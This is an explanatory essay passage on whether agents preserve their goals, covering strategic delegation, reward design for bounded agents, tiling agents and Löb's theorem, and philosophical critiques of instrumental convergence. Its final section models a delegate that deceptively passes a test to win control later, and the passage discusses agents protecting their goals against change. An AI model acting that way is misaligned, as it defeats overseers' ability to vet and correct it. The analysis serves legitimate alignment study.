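Now one owner tells their manager to maximise profit plus 3 for every unit sold. The 3 affects only how the manager ranks outcomes and isn't part of the owner's profit. This manager will produce (15 − q)/2. The rival expects this higher output and cuts its own. The first company produces 6 units and the rival 3, so the margin is 3. The owner who chose the distorted goal earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

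| Goals of the two managers | Outputs | Margin | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| The first has a bonus of 3 per unit, and the rival knows | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| The first has a bonus of 3 per unit, and the rival doesn't know | 5.5 and 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 and 10 |
| Both have a bonus of 2.4 per unit, and both know | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

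The inequality V(u, w) ≤ V(u, u) assumes that the world responds only to the manager's actions. In the third row, the rival doesn't know about the bonus and produces 4 units as before, so the owner earns 13.75 instead of 16, as the inequality predicts. The bonus helps only if the rival reacts to the manager's goal itself, which breaks the assumption. In the terms used for planners whose reward functions may change, the goal is then not private. Each choice of w comes with its own probabilities, so we have to compare E_w[u | π_w] with E_u[u | π_u]. The proof of the inequality doesn't apply because it uses the same E on both sides.

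The rival must also believe that the goal will last. Once the rival has committed to producing 3 units, the first owner would earn more from a manager who maximised profit. That manager would produce 4.5 units, for a profit of 20.25 instead of 18. If the rival expects the owner to switch back, it has no reason to cut its output, and the owner loses the advantage. An owner who could commit to producing 6 units wouldn't need to distort the manager's goal.

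Both owners have the same temptation. If they give their managers bonuses of b and b′ per unit, the first owner earns

(12 − b − b′)(12 + 2b − b′)/9

and does best with b = (12 − b′)/4. This is 3 if the rival offers no bonus. When both owners choose the best response to each other, each offers 2.4 and earns 11.52, well below the 16 they would earn without bonuses. Neither can improve matters alone, because an owner who dropped the bonus would earn only 10.24. The buyers benefit, since they get 9.6 units at a lower price instead of 8.

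The best distortion depends on how the companies compete. Fershtman and Judd, and also Sklivas, find that when companies set prices instead of quantities and sell products that aren't identical, owners prefer managers who care less about sales than a profit-maximiser would. Such a manager charges more, and the rival responds by raising its own price.

### When the delegate is a poor planner

The inequality also assumes that each agent finds the best policy for its goal. Suppose a delegate looks only one step ahead and must choose between two doors. The left door yields 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while the right door yields nothing until the next step, when it yields 10. With u as its goal, the delegate goes left and gets 1. If its goal is instead w, which adds 2 points to u for choosing the right door, the delegate goes right and then collects the 10. A delegate that looked two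 steps ahead would have gone right even with u as its goal.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this search for the best w the optimal reward problem. They were interested in why animals play and explore when they gain nothing immediate from it. Evolution has the role of the designer here, and reproductive success, or fitness, is the valuation utility. In symbols, the problem is to find the w that maximises

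E[u | the behaviour of agent A when its reward function is w]

The average is over all environments the agent might face. A is a particular agent with all its limitations, and it may not find the policy π_w. If the search includes u, the best w does at least as well as u.

Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is a more general version of the optimal reward problem. An agent is boundedly optimal if its program is the best one its machine can run. Russell and Subramanian argue that designers should compare programs because they can't choose the agent's actions directly. In the optimal reward problem, the designer can change only the program's reward function.

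Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea with a simulated bird that looks for worms. The bird lives in a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so u is 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise. The bird's own reward function can also give points for novelty. An action's novelty score is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same place, so an action last taken there one step ago scores 0 and one last taken ten steps ago scores 0.9.

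In their first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reaching a worm sometimes required planning eight steps ahead. With u as its reward, a bird that could plan fewer steps often found no plan that reached a worm, so it moved at random. The researchers searched for the best w at each planning depth from 0 to 9. Novelty rewards greatly helped birds with intermediate depths by making their search for worms more systematic. A bird with the best w sometimes did at least as well as a bird with u that could plan two steps further. The best w gave no improvement at depth 0, where the bird acts at random whatever its reward, or at depth 8 and above, where it already plans perfectly.

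In their second experiment, the bird could plan without limit but could see a worm only in its own square. It also couldn't remember which corridors it had just checked. The researchers averaged the results over 200 runs of 200,000 steps each. These averages correspond to roughly the following totals per run.

| Agent | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Limited bird, rewarded only for worms | 2 |
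| Bird that moves at random | 1,200 |
| Limited bird with the best w found | 14,900 |
| Bird that keeps track of where the worm could be | 23,100 |

The best w gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating. The bird did far better by the designer's standard when it cared mostly about novelty, which the designer didn't value at all.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a different reward function. This follows from V(u, w) ≤ V(u, u) if the agent finds the best policy and the world doesn't react to its goal. A w chosen for a limited agent may therefore become harmful when the agent improves. A bird that could remember everything might still waste time on novelty if nobody changed its reward function. The designer would have to choose w again after each upgrade.

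It can also be hard to find a good w. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions on an agent in a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function still favoured opening boxes, so the agent had learned the route between them by the time food arrived. Other reward functions made the agent open boxes even more often, but it then neglected to eat. Rewarding box-opening helped this slow learner only when the reward was the right size. Singh and colleagues could find that size because they measured how much the agent ate under every candidate.

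Later methods adjust the reward as the agent learns. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, use the agent's experience to improve its reward function step by step. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) includes a simple case in which a learner starts out choosing actions at random. The designer first penalises only the worst action and rewards all the others equally. Once the learner has dropped that action, the designer penalises the next worst as well. With five actions, four such updates leave only the best.

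### Wrong beliefs, payments and goals about goals

A different goal can also correct for a delegate's false beliefs. Suppose a driver can take a fast road, worth 10 without an accident and −90 with one, or a slow road worth 5. The owner thinks the chance of an accident is 20%, so the fast road has an expected value of −10. The driver thinks it is 1%, expects 9 from the fast road, and takes it. If w assigns −1,000 to an accident instead, the driver expects −0.1 from the fast road and takes the slow one. The owner's expected result rises from −10 to 5. The inequality fails here because the owner and the driver use different probabilities, even though the driver's skill and the reactions of others are unchanged.

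In another bird experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the bird's model was wrong about a dark room. The bird couldn't tell the room's two squares apart, and kept going in and out on the same side, trying to come out on the other. Adding a penalty to its reward function for being in places it predicted badly made it walk around the room, and it ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 14. The same reward function also worked well in a room with a strong fan that the bird's model didn't represent properly, so a designer may not always need to design a new one for each environment.

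Outside payments are a simpler exception. In the three-option example, a u-agent would become a v-agent for any payment worth more than 4 units of u. The payer, like the rival company, is responding to the agent's goal.

The agent's utility function may also refer to goals directly. Suppose u gives 5 extra points if the agent wants v, perhaps because its designers thought v was the more acceptable motive. In the same example, becoming a v-agent is then worth 6 + 5 = 11, against 10 for keeping u. This time the gain doesn't depend on anyone else's response. Having the goal is part of the outcome that u scores, so two successors could take the same actions and still receive different scores.

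### What remains of goal preservation

As in Omohundro's own exceptions, the agent still judges successors by u. The owner of the first company still wants profit, and the designer of the bird still wants it to eat worms. But the best successor by u may have a different goal, so the argument for goal preservation works only where the assumptions of the inequality hold.

The exceptions don't apply equally to every agent. A machine that considers changing its own goal normally passes its beliefs on to its successor, so it has little reason to correct for a difference in beliefs. It may have reason to correct for poor planning, but poor planning also makes it harder to work out which goal would help. It could learn this from experience, as in the method of Sorg, Lewis and Singh. But that method still adjusts the reward according to the original objective, so only the agent's working goal changes.

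Competition can require a more complete change. If the manager who wants extra sales secretly kept profit as a higher goal, they would cut output as soon as the rival committed. A rival that could read the manager's mind would foresee this and wouldn't give way. An artificial agent may therefore have to give up its old goal in a way that others can verify and that it can't reverse to gain the advantage. The duopoly, where both owners choose the same bonus, fits Miller and Yampolskiy's suggestion that competing machines might converge on similar utility functions. It also shows that such convergence can leave everyone involved worse off by their original standards.

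Even in the duopoly, only a limited range of goals is better than u. If the rival maximises profit, a bonus of 3 per unit raises the first owner's profit from 16 to 18, but a bonus of 6 leaves it at 16, and a bonus of 9 reduces it to 10. An agent with good reason to change its goal therefore still has reason to reject most alternatives.

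## Successors that cannot be predicted, and objections to the goal-preservation argument

To compute V(u, w), an evaluator first works out everything a w-maximiser would do. It can do this only if it plans at least as well as the successor. If the successor plans better, the evaluator has no policy to score with u.

In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares studied this problem for machines that design more capable versions of themselves. Their institute, MIRI, announced the work in *New report* (2015), which explains their central idea, the Vingean principle. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor more abstractly. The usual model of expected utility maximisation does not allow this, because it requires the agent to work through the successor's possible actions one by one.

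An online article, also called *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win and would do so effectively.

Reasoning of this kind can still set a lower limit on a successor's value. Suppose the evaluator has found a plan worth 6 by u. If it knows that the successor maximises u, shares its beliefs and will consider that plan, the successor is worth at least 6, whatever it ends up doing. If the successor instead maximises a function w that is within e of u on every outcome, it is worth at least 6 − 2e, or 4 when e = 1, by the same steps that limit an owner's loss from a nearly correct goal. But if the evaluator has no limit on e, it has no lower limit on the successor's value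 and would have to predict the successor's actions. So an agent has an extra reason to want successors that share its goal, because it can trust them without predicting what they will do.

### Proving that a successor is safe

The lower limit of 6 depends on the evaluator knowing how the successor chooses. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether an agent could formally prove such facts about its successor. A tiling agent approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

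Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Since it can't list the successor's actions, it has to prove in general that every action the successor takes will be safe.

Löb's theorem blocks a simple proof that the successor is safe. The proof is that the successor acts only when T proves that an action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so the action is safe. The agent would have to prove within T that whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, for any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. If T could prove this about all its own proofs, it would therefore prove every statement, including that 1 = 2.

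To prove the theorem, we use Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two results it proves P. By assumption, T proves that if it proves P, then P is true, so P follows. We can carry out this reasoning inside T, so T proves that if T proves L, then P. That statement is L, so T proves L. T also proves that it proves L, and therefore proves P.

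The agent therefore can't approve a successor that is as trustworthy as itself. It could approve one with a weaker theory, since a strong theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the next successor would need a still weaker theory, so each upgrade would leave the agent able to prove less.

Parametric polymorphism is one way around the obstacle. The agent's theory includes an unspecified number κ, and the agent aims to keep the world safe for at least κ steps. When the successor proves that the world will be safe for κ steps, the agent concludes only that it will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step the agent is about to take brings the total back to κ, so the successor can use exactly the same theory. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the drawback is that the agent thinks its successors might become inconsistent after the κth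 step but doesn't care what happens after that. In effect, the designers have made the proof possible by changing the valuation utility to one that ignores the more distant future.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, programmed a theorem prover to move from "P is provable" to P. Their approach has a different drawback, because it assumes that a large cardinal exists. A large cardinal is a kind of infinity so big that its existence can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

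An agent that reasons with probabilities may not need either method. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct such agents, though he didn't show that they tile. Demski and colleagues sketch some tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility and use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Fallenstein and Soares also thought real machines were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied proof because it seemed the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

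### Which errors get worse

Without proofs, an agent will sometimes approve a successor it should have rejected. How much this matters depends on the source of the mistake. Tětek and colleagues compare four cases: the agent makes slightly suboptimal choices, has a slightly wrong utility function, has slightly wrong beliefs, or discounts the future too heavily. For a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas give the following limits on the agent's loss.

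| Error | Most the agent can lose | Does self-modification raise the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short of the best by up to 0.01 | 0.01 at first, all 10 units by step 67 | Yes |
| Utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 of 10 | No |
| Probabilities are off by up to 0.01 per step | 1.65 of 10 | No |
| The correct discount factor is 0.99 | About 87 of 100 | No |

An agent with any of the last three errors still chooses perfectly by its own mistaken standards. It therefore has no reason to install a worse successor, and it can lose no more than an agent that can't modify itself. The perfect-rationality theorem of Everitt and colleagues is the special case where the first error is zero, and Tětek and colleagues derive it from their own result in a few lines.

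A limit that doesn't grow can still be very high, as the last row shows. Suppose one plan brings 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, while another brings nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever after. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the plans at about 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, they are worth about 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses about 86 units without modifying itself. Its later versions may repeat this mistake, but they have no reason to make a worse one.

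The limit in the first row also holds only on average. The agent could install a successor that does nothing useful after a percept that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. This lowers expected utility by at most 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error, but if the percept occurs, the agent loses all utility from then on.

It might help if the agent knew it was prone to such errors and took more care over changes to itself. Tětek and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because the agent's thinking about its own errors would be subject to the same error. They leave open whether an agent would be more reluctant to modify itself in a different model, where it could reason about its limits more precisely than about everything else.

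These results are consistent with the inequality V(u, w) ≤ V(u, u), but they make it a weaker basis for predicting behaviour. An imperfect agent may install a successor with a different goal, even though that successor is no better than one with the same goal.

### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question the same step for agents that make no mistakes. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that almost any capable agent will pursue certain intermediate aims, including preserving its goals, whatever it ultimately wants. In the abstract, they distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Supporters of the thesis rely only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can drop a goal without violating means-rationality,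 because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. Nobody offers her any on Monday, and that night she abandons the goal. On Tuesday she turns down a slice, but by then eating it is no longer her goal.

In an online discussion of the paper, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The paper therefore doesn't dispute that V(u, w) is lower than V(u, u) by Ronya's utility function on Monday. The disagreement is over whether that makes it irrational for her to choose w.

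A critic in the same discussion thinks it does. The critic adapts another of the paper's examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal after the first unless she presses a button. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that pressing the button is necessary. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that an agent that fails because it abandoned its goal always fails after it has stopped having that goal. The critic answers that an agent is irrational because it neglects a necessary means, not because it fails, and Marian neglects one on the first day.

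The critic seems to be right about expected utility maximisers. A utility function scores whole histories, so Marian's function on the first day already gives a low score to any history in which the wall is still unpainted on the second. Southan defines a goal more loosely, as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and perhaps an intention can lapse. Another commenter doubted that such an end counts as a goal if the agent has no desire to achieve it. Someone who tells their boss that their goal is to finish a report, but who doesn't want to finish it, is closer to lying.

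One commenter thought that whether an agent protects its goal depends on which utility function it uses to score later steps. It protects its goal if it scores them all with its present function, but if it scores each step with the function it has by then, it would like to switch at once to a very easy goal, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan rejects the comparison with hedonistic agents because the paper doesn't claim that dropping a goal satisfies anything, only that it leaves nothing unsatisfied.

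We could try to model this by counting only failures. Suppose Ronya loses a point whenever she fails at a goal she has at the time. If she is sure to eat the cake, keeping the goal and dropping it both score 0, so she may do either. But if there is a 10% chance that something will stop her, keeping the goal has an expected score of −0.1 and dropping it still scores 0. This gives her a reason to drop the goal, and she would have a stronger reason to drop a harder one. On this model, an agent is indifferent between keeping and dropping a goal only when it is certain to achieve that goal.

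Southan would probably not accept the model either, since he says the argument isn't about any specific utility function and doesn't predict what an agent will do. That also limits the argument's practical importance, because a machine built to score the future with its present function will protect that function whether or not philosophers would call it irrational to do otherwise.

The argument does count against the broader claim that rationality alone would lead almost any capable machine to preserve its goals. One commenter suggested other reasons to expect goal preservation: humans roughly judge the future by their present goals, current AI systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it assumes more than the instrumental convergence thesis does, since the thesis is supposed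 to cover even a superintelligence unlike anything we know. On these grounds, the prediction depends on how people build the machine, as the differences between realistic, ignorant and hedonistic agents would suggest.

### Goals that aren't final

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) objects to the idea that an artificial agent must have a fixed final goal, arguing that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. AI researchers usually call a machine autonomous if it works towards a fixed final goal without human guidance. Philosophers use "autonomy" for something stronger, the capacity to choose one's own goals or principles.

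He also discusses a machine that exists only to make paperclips. As Dennis (2020) reports in a reply to his paper, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, he argues that "paperclip" doesn't provide a completely objective measure, and that it is hard to imagine a superintelligence that could never revise its concept of a paperclip, for instance to take account of what paperclips are for. Dennis also finds this hard to imagine, but isn't convinced that such a machine therefore couldn't exist.

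The goal-preservation argument assumes that the agent has one complete utility function, which may not be true. Suppose u counts pieces of bent wire that hold paper together, and the agent then invents a magnetic fastener. One extension of u counts the fastener as a paperclip and another doesn't, though both agree with u about everything the agent has made before. The inequality can't determine which extension the agent should adopt, because it requires a u that already scores every history.

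Totschnig also thinks that an agent would change its goals guided by its values, which are higher standards that give the goals their authority. Dennis describes how a programmer might build something similar, with one utility function above others. Let r score benefits to humanity, and suppose a day of making paperclips is worth 5 by r while they are scarce but 1 once there are enough. A day of making blankets is always worth 3. Let p count paperclips and q count blankets. The machine starts with p because V(r, p) = 5 and V(r, q) = 3. When V(r, p) falls to 1, it replaces p with q.

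The machine's goals change, but it uses r to judge every change, so r is the valuation utility and p and q are successive decision utilities. This is consistent with the inequality. Dennis expects Totschnig to object that r is now the final goal and that the machine still isn't fully autonomous. She thinks this is unclear as long as philosophers disagree about what autonomy means, and says that many people would call such a machine autonomous based on its behavior.

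If r can change too, and the agent has no further standard for judging the change, then V(u, w) has no fixed first argument. We then can't use the inequality to predict what the agent will do, although it doesn't become false. Totschnig concludes that people can't make a superintelligence safe by choosing its goals well. Dennis replies that a fully autonomous machine could still be friendly if people can fix its values and specify them accurately.

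She also rejects the claim that a rational agent would never take an action that changes its goal, because that claim assumes perfect prediction. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so any real agent may alter its utility function by accident. An agent with limited time might even do so deliberately, because it may accept the first action that looks good enough. Suppose the agent with u = (10, 6, 0) for the options A, B and C accepts anything worth at least 5. Turning into an agent that maximises v = (6, 10, 0) is worth 6, so it may agree. It would still refuse to become an agent that maximises w = (0, 8, 12), since that is worth 0. Like the argument of Tětek and colleagues, this one doesn't dispute the inequality, only the inference from it to how an agent will behave.

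### When the decision utility is uncertain

Dennis mentions that we could also describe an agent that settles for a good enough action as maximising a more complicated utility function. The agent above, for example, behaves like a maximiser of (1, 1, 0) that breaks ties by taking the first option it finds. If it picks A, an observer can't tell whether it maximises (1, 1, 0) or u.

Watching more of an agent's choices helps identify its utility function only if the candidate functions would lead to different choices. Suppose an owner with utility function u is considering handing control to a delegate, and has seen it choose B when only A and B were available. This rules out u as the delegate's decision utility, but it doesn't distinguish v from w, because both rank B above A. Once C is also available, an agent with utility function v will still choose B, but one with w will choose C.

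Choices also depend on what the agent believes. The driver who scored an accident at −90 took the fast road because they thought the chance of one was only 1%. Another driver might take it knowing the chance is 20%, because they score an accident at only −10. The fast road is worth 6 to them, against 5 for the slow one. Learning the true chance would make the first driver slow down, but the second driver already knows it.

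The owner can deal with this uncertainty by giving each possible decision utility a probability. The value of a delegate is then

Σ P(w) × V(u, w)

where the sum is over all the functions that the delegate might be maximising. If the delegate is equally likely to maximise v or w, handing over the choice among A, B and C is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 to the owner. If the owner could get 4 by keeping control, the delegate should get it only if the probability of v is above two thirds. When the owner is also unsure about the delegate's beliefs or planning ability, the sum has to include a probability for each combination.

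The owner should average the values, not the utility functions. The delegate will choose either B or C, and the correct value is 3. The even mixture of v and w is (3, 9, 6), and an agent that maximised it would choose B, which is worth 6 to the owner, but no such agent exists. V is linear in its first argument, so an owner who is unsure how to judge outcomes can mix the candidate utility functions first, provided they share a common scale. Mixing first can give the wrong answer when the uncertainty is about the second argument, as it is here.

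The owner can benefit from testing the delegate before deciding whether to give it control. If the owner offers a choice between B and C, a v-agent will take B and a w-agent will take C. The owner can then give control only to a v-agent, which raises the expected value from 4 to ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5. The test is therefore worth up to 1 unit.

This assumes that the delegate treats the test as an ordinary choice. A w-agent that knows what depends on the result might pick B, giving up 4 units of its own utility for a chance to choose C later. If the owner thinks a w-agent would do this 80% of the time, seeing the delegate pick B raises the probability that it maximises v only from 50% to about 56%, and handing over control is then worth 3.3. The owner does better to keep control whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. It helps only if the owner thinks a w-agent is less than 50% likely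 to pick B.
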